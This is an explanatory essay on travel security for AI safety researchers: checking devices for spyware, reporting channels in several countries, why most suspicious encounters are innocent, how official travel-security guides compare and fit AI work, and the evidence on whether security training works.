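A researcher who has received no spyware warning can still have her phone checked. Amnesty International's Security Lab released the Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free tool for civil society, in 2021. It searches a phone's backup or system logs for traces of known spyware, such as web addresses used in earlier attacks. Reading the results takes training, so most researchers would do better to ask Access Now's helpline.

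A clean result proves little, because the toolkit can find only what investigators have already seen elsewhere, some spyware deletes its traces, and Android phones generally keep fewer useful logs than iPhones. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, that spyware had targeted him. Citizen Lab examined his Android phone and could not confirm an infection, but cautioned that the phone might have overwritten the relevant logs.

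Suppose a researcher receives a warning from Apple and thinks there is a 50% chance that their device is infected. If a check catches half of all infections and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 33%. The detection rate in this example is a guess, because nobody knows what share of infections these tools miss.

Laptops are no easier to check. Antivirus software finds common malware, and reinstalling the system removes most of it, but neither addresses a device hidden inside the laptop or altered start-up software. A company that recorded the start-up software's settings before the trip can check afterwards whether they have changed. An individual whose $250 travel laptop spent two days with border officers should probably replace it.

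No check can reliably show whether someone copied a disk, because copying may leave no trace. If a device was out of the researcher's control, her employer should assume that someone copied everything on it, and cancel or change whatever it can.

### Who takes reports

A researcher should report first to her own organisation, which can decide whether to involve the authorities. *Safeguarding Academia* lists the US reporting channels shown in the table below. US universities with clearance for classified work have to report suspicious contacts, but reporting is voluntary for most other people.

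| Country | A suspicious approach | A hacked account or device | Advice for universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The local FBI field office, or the FBI's tip line | The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center | The campus research security office |
| United Kingdom | MI5, through its website, or the police | The National Cyber Security Centre | The government's Research Collaboration Advice Team |
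| Canada | The Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the federal police | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | The government's Research Security Centre |
| Australia | The National Security Hotline | ReportCyber, a government website | The university's own foreign-interference contact |

A traveler who gets into trouble while still abroad should call her consulate. U15 and Universities Canada advise Canadians to do so as soon as they suspect that someone is cultivating or trying to entrap them.

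A researcher without a security team can follow the same steps with a trusted colleague, much as Alex Engler did when he asked other people in his field about a strange invitation. If an AI company's confidential information may be involved, she should call that company's security team first, because the company has the most to lose and has staff on duty at night. Conference organisers may be able to tell her whether the man who approached her at the coffee table was a registered attendee. She can report the approach to the police or the FBI without describing the secrets he was after.

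A researcher who reports a contact to the FBI may never hear back. In many of the FBI's 56 field offices, counterintelligence squads have 50% to 60% of their posts filled, according to NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026). Its five anonymous sources said that a shortage of analysts had made it harder to open investigations. The FBI called this false and said its counterintelligence task forces had grown to more than 1,500 people. The Trump administration has also disbanded a strike force that had brought 25 criminal cases over technology theft by the end of 2024, as Prokerala reported, though in November it announced a new task force on foreign misuse of advanced AI. Even a well-staffed investigation can take years and end with someone quietly leaving the country, so not hearing back isn't evidence that the contact was innocent.

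Some Chinese researchers have to report whom they met abroad because officials have told them to. Western colleagues should assume that these reports may include their conversations, and shouldn't hold this against the researchers.

### Why most odd encounters are innocent

The best figures on what becomes of such reports come from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). In fiscal 2025, the agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents from the more than 22,000 reports it received, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). That is about 13 incidents per 100 reports, up from about 8 the year before.

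Officials at the agency have given other counts. One described 3,000 to 4,000 of 32,000 yearly reports as serious, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Another said 4,000 or 5,000 out of 30,000 were credible, according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. "Serious", "credible" and "incident" may not mean the same thing, and the agency's definitions have varied. For fiscal 2018, DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* counted just 6,026 suspicious contacts, including only those that were at least as likely as not to involve an improper attempt to get information or compromise an employee. Still, on all the recent counts, at least five out of six reports fell short of the agency's threshold.

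The figures come from cleared defence contractors and universities, not from AI companies as such, though foreign entities did seek AI-enabled software among other technologies. Approaches to experts, through methods familiar to academics such as offers of consulting work, peer review requests and conference invitations, made up 28% of incidents, up from 21% in the previous edition, released in January (DCSA, 2026).

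Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, helps explain why so many reports lead nowhere. In terms of odds, it is:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × how many times likelier the sign is from a collector than from an innocent person

Suppose 2% of the strangers who start talking to the evaluator at conferences are collectors. One stranger keeps steering the conversation back to her testing schedule, which a collector is ten times as likely to do as anyone else. The odds that he is a collector rise from 2:98 to 20:98, which is a 20 in 118 chance, or about 17%.

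Counting people gives the same answer. If she met 1,000 strangers, 20 would be collectors and 980 would be innocent. If half the collectors and one in 20 of the others behaved this way, that would be 10 collectors and 49 innocent people.

The 2% is invented, and the 17% result depends heavily on it. If 0.2% of strangers were collectors, the same behaviour would mean about a 2% chance that a stranger was a collector, and if 10% were, the chance would be about 53%. The 17% is close to the agency's 13% only by coincidence.

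A 17% chance easily justifies a report, which takes ten minutes and does the man little harm if it stays confidential. But he is about five times as likely to be innocent as not, and he could lose a visa or a job if she accused him publicly, so the chance is too low to justify an accusation. Her report should describe what he did and leave out her suspicions about him.

Reports are also more useful when combined. If a colleague from another organisation had the same experience with the same man, the chance would rise again, but to less than the 67% or so that a second tenfold increase would give. The two experiences aren't independent, because someone who is simply nosy will be nosy with both people.

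The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, notes that people who collect information through academic or business posts may do so unwittingly, and that China and Iran may pressure their citizens abroad to report on research (ODNI, 2026).

### Why people stay silent

An evaluator trained to deflect questions may not want to admit that she failed to do so during small talk. Someone who spent the night with a stranger has more to be embarrassed about, and someone who used her own phone against the rules has to admit that to make a report.

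Researchers on work visas may worry that contact with the FBI will draw attention to their immigration status, or that losing their job would force them to leave the country. Speaking to an agent is generally voluntary in the United States, but lying to one is a crime, so they should have a lawyer present. Their employer can pay for a lawyer who represents them rather than the company.

Some Chinese researchers also fear for relatives at home. *Safeguarding Academia* describes a Chinese student in Boston who threatened another over pro-democracy fliers and said he would alert China's security services so they could target her family. He received a nine-month prison sentence in 2024. If a researcher fears this, her employer can file the report without naming her.

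The fear of losing one's job is probably harder to remove. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers after a dispute over outside contacts may discourage people at any AI company from admitting that they talked too freely. When DCSA released its report in January, it urged companies to empower employees to report suspicious contacts, but employees need to know what will happen to them if they do.

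Aviation has a good model for encouraging people to report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers and removed their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, though the waiver doesn't cover crimes or aircraft accidents. An AI company could similarly promise in writing not to punish travellers for unintentional mistakes they report promptly, and name one person outside the traveller's chain of command to receive reports. Small nonprofits could share such a person.

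An insider could abuse a promise like this by reporting a small slip to hide a deliberate leak. The promise should therefore cover only the mistake the traveller reports, not anything worse that an investigation finds later.

Debriefing everyone after every trip also helps, because then nobody stands out by asking for a meeting. It also helps to tell people what came of their report, as Google did with the engineer approached at the gym.

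An employer can roughly gauge whether its staff trust the reporting system by counting reports. Most odd encounters are innocent, so even a company that no intelligence collector has targeted should receive a few. If its staff take 300 trips a year and nobody reports anything, they are probably keeping odd encounters to themselves.

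## What official and professional guidance says, and how well it fits

Security agencies, universities and professional magazines publish travel advice, most of it free, that employers can use instead of writing every rule themselves. The advice is aimed at academics and business travellers, so AI safety researchers can use some of it unchanged but need to adapt the rest.

### The main guides

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, not to be confused with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre) published *Safeguarding Academia* for American universities in August 2025. Most of the bulletin is about talent programmes, undisclosed foreign funding and suspicious consulting work. One page gives eight travel tips, such as deciding in advance which areas of research to discuss and, if feasible, using a different phone and email account abroad. Another tip tells travellers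 to "enable device decryption", which presumably should say "encryption". The centre calls China the most active espionage threat and adds that its concern is with the Chinese government, not Chinese people.

The British equivalent is *Countries and Conferences*, from the National Protective Security Authority, the part of MI5 that advises businesses and universities. It tells academics to do a risk assessment that suits the destination and purpose of the trip, and to find out who has to approve it. It also explains the foreign laws behind the advice. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets intelligence agencies compel Chinese people and organisations to help them, and Russia's SORM system lets the security service monitor phone and internet traffic without telling the companies that carry it. Parts of the guide are out of date. A copy dated June 2024 still sends readers to the Foreign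 and Commonwealth Office, which became part of a new department in 2020.

Canada's guide, which U15 and Universities Canada wrote with a government working group in 2019, gives five reasons why someone might target a Canadian researcher:

- the subject of her research
- her access to partners, such as companies and government departments
- her access to the United States
- the country she is visiting
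- the people she is travelling with, such as officials or university leaders

The Canadian guidance wasn't written with AI in mind, but its points about access to partners and to the United States fit an evaluator's position well. Her own papers may be public, and an intelligence collector may be interested in her mainly as a route to an American company.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the NSF SECURE Center to help universities with research security, meaning the policies that protect research from theft and foreign interference. The centre's *Travel Resource Guide* (2026) is for the officers who run these policies, and offers checklists, a briefing outline and a list of "red flag" events that travellers should report. The State University of New York hosts the guide and is sometimes mistaken for its author.

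The centre's guidance includes three case studies. In one, China ordered hotels near the 2008 Olympics to install software that monitored guests' internet use. The other two are about scientists whom American officials accused of smuggling biological samples into the United States. None describes a researcher who lost information abroad. The centre also lists signs of a tapped phone, such as clicking sounds on calls and a battery that drains quickly. These are unreliable, because old batteries drain quickly too and good spyware gives the owner no sign.

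*Traveling for Work?* is a 2023 article in *Security Management*, the magazine of the security professionals' association ASIS International, and not a formal ASIS standard. It gives five tips from Peter Warmka, a former CIA officer who now trains organisations to resist the kind of approaches he used to make. He says he often approached conference speakers after their talks, because the programme listed where they would be and a compliment got them talking. He would also say something false about a technology so that the target would correct him, a technique much like the one the man at the coffee table in Singapore used on the evaluator. His claim that over 90% of successful data breaches begin with some form of social engineering is unsourced.

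A small AI safety nonprofit might get more from advice for start-ups. In 2024 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) launched a joint campaign for small technology companies that includes a separate travel guide. The US NCSC's *Secure Innovation* page advises these companies to write down whom to call in an incident and to handle staff reports without blame. *Secure Innovation Companies Summary* (2023), an earlier leaflet from CPNI, the predecessor of Britain's NPSA, also tells them to have security procedures for international travel.

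The US government has since archived its copy of the *Secure Innovation* page and no longer updates it. The centre behind the page has gone from six senior and assistant directors to one acting director, according to *ODNI Planning Job Cuts at Intelligence Coordination Centers* (Collins, 2025). Its parent office announced a 30% staff cut in July 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Travellers who rely on American guidance should therefore check its date.

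### How the guides compare

| | US NCSC | NPSA (UK) | U15 and Universities Canada | NSF SECURE Center | Security Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Clear sensitive data first; use a different phone if feasible | Take clean devices and keep them with you | Use travel-only devices; assume any that leave your sight are compromised | Borrow a clean device or clean your own; always use a VPN | Never lend your phone; don't trust the hotel safe |
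| Disclosure of travel | Treats breaking travel-reporting rules as a sign of insider risk | Ask who must approve the trip, and whether industry partners need notice | Give the university a travel plan; register with the government | Leaves this to each university | No advice |
| Topics to avoid | Decide in advance what you can't discuss | The same, after checking contracts and export law | Sensitive research, in public or with new contacts | Unpublished work, colleagues' work, technical help on lab tours | No list; ask the stranger questions instead |
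| Gifts and paid invitations | Disclose foreign funding; be wary of consulting offers | Declare payments and valuable gifts; don't plug in free USB sticks | Scan gifts for viruses; no advice on payments | Follow the university's gift policy | No advice |
| Personal relationships | Notice who wants further contact | Avoid conduct that could expose you to pressure | Refuse offers of companionship | Be wary of flattery and of online requests from strangers | Don't post photos that suggest a weakness |
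| Reporting | Campus security office or the FBI | Head of department, on return | Consulate at once, then the university | Research security officer or IT team | No advice |
| Countries named | China above all, and Russia | China and Russia, for their laws | None | A few, such as China, Russia and Iran, as examples | None |

The guides agree most about devices, and their advice largely matches the preparation steps described earlier. They disagree about cloud storage. Canadian guidance advises against opening it abroad if possible, because an attacker who compromises the laptop could then reach everything stored there. Tennessee Tech, a public university, tells its researchers to keep files in approved cloud storage instead of on the laptop, in case it is stolen. The separate trip account recommended earlier reduces both risks.

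British guidance also allows academics to wait until they return to report something suspicious, while Canadian guidance is to call a consulate at once. The Canadian advice is better for a suspected recruitment attempt or a stolen laptop, since an employer can cancel a stolen login within minutes of hearing about it.

Only the Canadian guidance is blunt about romance. Its advice to refuse all companionship is probably the advice travellers are least likely to follow at a week-long conference. It also recommends leaving the radio on in an empty hotel room. A traveller who finds one instruction silly may take the next one less seriously.

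### Rules that bind

Tennessee Tech's *Foreign Travel Security* page bars researchers from taking university devices to China, Iran, Russia or North Korea, even to change planes, except for freshly wiped laptops from the university's loan scheme. The rule is clear and the loan is free, but the rule depends on the destination, not on what the researcher knows. The university strongly discourages taking its ordinary devices to 33 other places, including Taiwan and Cyprus. Singapore is on neither list, though its penalties for refusing to unlock a device are harsher than Hong Kong's.

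Colorado State University's *Foreign Travel Security* page tells travellers to contact the university's export-control office before certain trips, including those to high-risk countries, those with unpublished research data, and any with a laptop or mobile device. Almost everyone travels with a phone, so the office must either review nearly every trip or rely on many travellers not following the rule.

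US federal rules reach more people. In January 2021 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, told agencies to require research security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. The White House set out the details in July 2024 in *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024). The programmes must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, general research security and export controls. Researchers on federal awards who travel abroad for work must take travel-security training at least every six years. If the funding agency considers an award risky enough, their university must also keep a record of their trips.

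The training obligation starts a year after a federal agency releases a suitable course. In September 2025 COGR, an association of research universities, listed that course as still pending. The University of Montana's *Foreign Travel Security* page says researchers must complete the training before travelling abroad, but that it isn't available yet. The University of Oregon's *Foreign Travel Security Training* page already requires researchers named on federal awards to complete training, whoever pays for the trip.

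General research security training is further along. The Energy and Agriculture Departments, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) now require it, and NASA set August 2026 as its start date, according to NDSU's *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies*. NIH's rule covers applications due from 25 May 2026, and senior staff must have completed the training within the previous 12 months (UCSF, 2026). NSF offers four free online modules of up to an hour each. One covers international collaboration, but none is devoted to travel, although the 2022 law behind the training lists international travel among its topics.

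A professor who studies AI safety on an NSF grant has to take this training. The rules don't cover staff at an AI company without federal grants, and few AI safety nonprofits receive close to $50 million in federal funding. So the people with the most to lose on a trip are mostly not covered.

### What computing and AI bodies offer

Under the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, members should keep information confidential unless it is evidence of a breach of the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. The code has no advice on travel. The code of ethics of IEEE, the engineers' association, and the code of conduct of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, also cover professional behaviour, not espionage. None of these bodies seems to have a well-known guide to travel security.

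Of the material published by AI safety nonprofits, METR's account of how it protects confidential information probably comes closest to what a travelling researcher needs, because it covers awkward questions from strangers. But it describes one organisation's practice, and a traveller would still need advice on borders, hotels and invitations.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff presumably follow the civil service's advice for official visits. UK Government Security's *Overseas travel* page tells officials to complete any required training, give their manager an itinerary and check with departmental security before taking official devices on a private trip. An academic who works with the institute may have no such department to support her.

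### Applying one guide to a dialogue in Shanghai

The guides assume that a traveller has an institution with a security office, that someone clearly owns the information she carries, and that she should keep quiet unless she has a reason to speak. These assumptions usually hold for a university chemist, but often not for an independent evaluator at a meeting between researchers from rival states.

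Suppose the evaluator works for a nonprofit with six staff and joins a three-day dialogue in Shanghai, where American and Chinese researchers will discuss how to test AI models for dangerous behaviour and try to agree on a joint statement. Her director gives her the NSF SECURE Center's guide.

Its first step is a flow chart that classifies travellers as basic or high-risk. Anyone who works on "critical and emerging technologies" is high-risk, wherever they are going. The White House's 2024 list of these technologies includes AI and names technologies for making AI safer. The evaluator would therefore get the high-risk checklist even for a workshop in Toronto, and after a few such trips she might stop reading it closely.

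The guide tells her to ask her research security officer about a loaner device, but her nonprofit has no such officer. The guide also tells her to always use a VPN, and to use her institution's in countries such as China that restrict commercial VPNs, but her nonprofit pays for a commercial one. She would do better to stay logged out of work accounts and take a device with nothing sensitive on it.

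The red flags cause the most trouble. There are eight, and at least four would describe the dialogue's own programme:

- **A closed-door meeting, or one without phones.** Participants in such dialogues often meet privately so that they can speak candidly, and either side may want the phones left outside.
- **Any written or verbal agreement made without first contacting the research security officer.** The participants have come to agree on a statement, and they may still be changing the wording at 10pm on the last night.
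- **Questions about unpublished research.** Her counterparts will ask what she is working on because that is the subject of the meeting.
- **Research advice to foreign colleagues.** Explaining how to design a good safety test is one of her reasons for going. The guide's warning still matters if she holds controlled technology, since advice on that could break export law.

In the earlier conference example, persistent questions were a useful sign because a collector was ten times as likely as other attendees to ask them. If nearly everyone at the dialogue asks about unpublished work, a collector might be only 1.1 times as likely to do so, and such a question would raise a 2% chance that someone is a collector to only 2.2%. If she reported all 20 of her counterparts for asking, her director would learn almost nothing about which of them might be collectors.

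The other red flags apply in Shanghai as much as anywhere else: a stranger asking her to carry a package home, signs that someone has searched her luggage, or an official taking her laptop away.

It is even harder to work out who owns the information the evaluator carries. The British guide does suggest checking whether an industry partner's contract requires notice of travel, but she may have such contracts with four companies, along with methods that belong to her nonprofit and general knowledge that belongs to nobody. One company might let her describe a type of test that another considers confidential, and no single person can give her permission for everything.

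The University of Aberdeen's *Security When Working Overseas* page, which applies the British guidance, tells staff to keep their talks and conversations with colleagues strictly to public information. If both sides at a meeting in Shanghai did this, they could share only what they could already read in each other's papers, which would defeat the purpose of the trip. The US NCSC goes further and counts some public research as a loss. Citing a newspaper report, it attributes China's lead in one kind of nuclear reactor largely to Chinese use of publicly available American research. AI safety researchers often publish in the hope that people in other countries will use their work.

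These are reasons to adapt the guides rather than discard them. They suit a university-based AI safety researcher presenting a published paper quite well, and their device advice suits everyone. For the dialogue, the organisers could fill in for the missing security office by lending laptops to participants from small organisations, taking reports of odd approaches from both delegations, and sending out the draft statement two weeks early. The evaluator's director and each company could then tell her what she may share and which wording she may accept, so she would need to call home only about changes beyond those limits.

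### Whether training changes what people do

Nobody seems to have tested travel briefings in a controlled trial. The nearest good evidence is about training people to spot phishing emails, and it is discouraging.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked saw training, or an ordinary error page if they were in the control group. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who hadn't. Most employees spent very little time on the training page. Those who finished an interactive version were less likely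 to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training shown to employees after they clicked a phishing link didn't make them more resistant, and may have made them more likely to click again. Warnings on suspicious emails helped. A button for reporting those emails also helped, because enough employees reported new campaigns quickly for the company to act on them.

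*School of Phish* (Kumaraguru et al., 2009) reports an earlier, smaller trial with a better result. Among 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University, those trained in the same way were less likely to give information to fake sites, even 28 days later. This may be because volunteers pay more attention than hospital staff between patients.

A travel briefing may do better than an annual online course, because someone about to fly to Shanghai has a reason to listen. It also teaches different things, such as what to say to a nosy stranger. But it probably won't change behaviour much unless people practise. The Lain result also supports reporting systems, which need only a few alert people, over training that tries to make everyone alert.

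A direct trial of whether briefings prevent losses would be close to impossible. Suppose that travellers lose something sensitive on 1% of trips and that a briefing halves this to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need a number of trips in each group of about:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

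The 7.84 comes from the chosen power and significance level. A company whose staff take 300 trips a year would need about 31 years to record the roughly 9,300 trips required, and its records would leave out any loss that nobody noticed.

A trial of conversations would be much easier. An employer could tell staff that it will test them at some point, then have an actor approach them at an industry event and ask the kinds of questions a collector asks. If 40% of unbriefed staff and 20% of briefed staff gave something away, a trial with about 80 people in each group could detect the difference. No single nonprofit has 160 staff to test, but several organisations could run the trial together.

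Universities are only beginning to measure the problem. Newsroom America reported in September 2026 that Rice University had won NSF funding for the first national survey of research security.

### What the measures cost

If a university has 3,000 researchers who each spend four hours a year on the NSF modules, the training takes 12,000 hours, about what six full-time employees work in a year. NSF doesn't require all four modules, and a university can use a shorter course of its own.

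Lost collaboration is harder to measure and probably matters more. In July 2026 NSF announced that it would bar researchers from using its money to work with organisations on several US government restricted lists, or with their employees, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). The ban is due to take effect in the fiscal year that began in October. Since March 2025, one of these lists, kept by the Commerce Department, has included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which takes part in international safety discussions. An American academic could still meet its researchers at a workshop, but would probably break the rule by using an NSF grant to write up a joint safety test with them.

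Universities also worry about government review of their international work. In July 2026, Andrew Read, Penn State's head of research, told faculty that rules proposed by the White House budget office would require government approval for essentially every international element of federally funded research, according to WPSU's *Penn State head of research alerts faculty to increased federal scrutiny* (2026). He said this would slow even low-risk work and that officials should concentrate on high-risk projects. The administration says the rules would improve oversight of taxpayers' money. University leaders have a financial interest in lighter rules, but the objection to reviewing everything is sound, because reviewers who must check every project have less time for the dangerous ones. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*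 that NSF has since dropped some of its own most disputed proposals on grants, and that research groups are still asking it to refine its limits on international work.

Officials tend to count what they have stopped. In October the Pentagon finished audits of 30 universities and recorded more than 80 actions to end ties with foreign organisations of concern. That count doesn't show how many of those ties had leaked anything, or what research ended as a result.

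Travel rules burden some researchers more than others, and a travel interview that one researcher sees as a formality may feel like the start of an investigation to another. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022. In it, 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. The survey followed years of prosecutions under the China Initiative and a rise in anti-Asian violence, so travel rules can account for only part of the fear, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

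The 2024 White House guidelines forbid agencies from imposing requirements that lead to discrimination by national origin, and they tell agencies to keep paperwork light, especially for institutions with fewer resources. The British guide handles nationality better than most, noting that staff who are citizens of countries with weaker legal protections may be in more danger when they travel and asking managers to look after them.

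### Whether cheap precautions need proof

For some of the precautions in the guides, most of this evidence is beside the point, because they cost so little that they need hardly any proof. A precaution is worth taking if it lowers the chance of a loss by more than its cost divided by the harm the loss would do. Suppose a leak would cost the evaluator's nonprofit $200,000 in lost contracts. A pair of hardware security keys costs about $80, so they pay for themselves if they lower the chance of a leak by one in 2,500. The phishing campaigns against AI researchers make that believable without a trial.

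By the same calculation, though, declining the trip isn't worthwhile. If her nonprofit and its funders value her part in the dialogue at $30,000, staying at home would have to lower the chance of a leak by 15 percentage points to justify missing it. In the earlier example, that chance was 0.9% with her everyday devices, so staying at home could lower it by at most 0.9 points. These figures are invented, but her chance of a leak would have to be many times higher to change the answer.

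Easy precautions also take up attention. The Canadian checklist has about 30 items, and each takes only a minute or two to read, but the hospital employees who closed the training page were saving themselves about as much time. An employer should therefore start with the precautions that work even if the traveller forgets about them. Her briefing can then leave out advice about the hotel radio and focus on the few things she has to do herself, such as practising her answers aloud.
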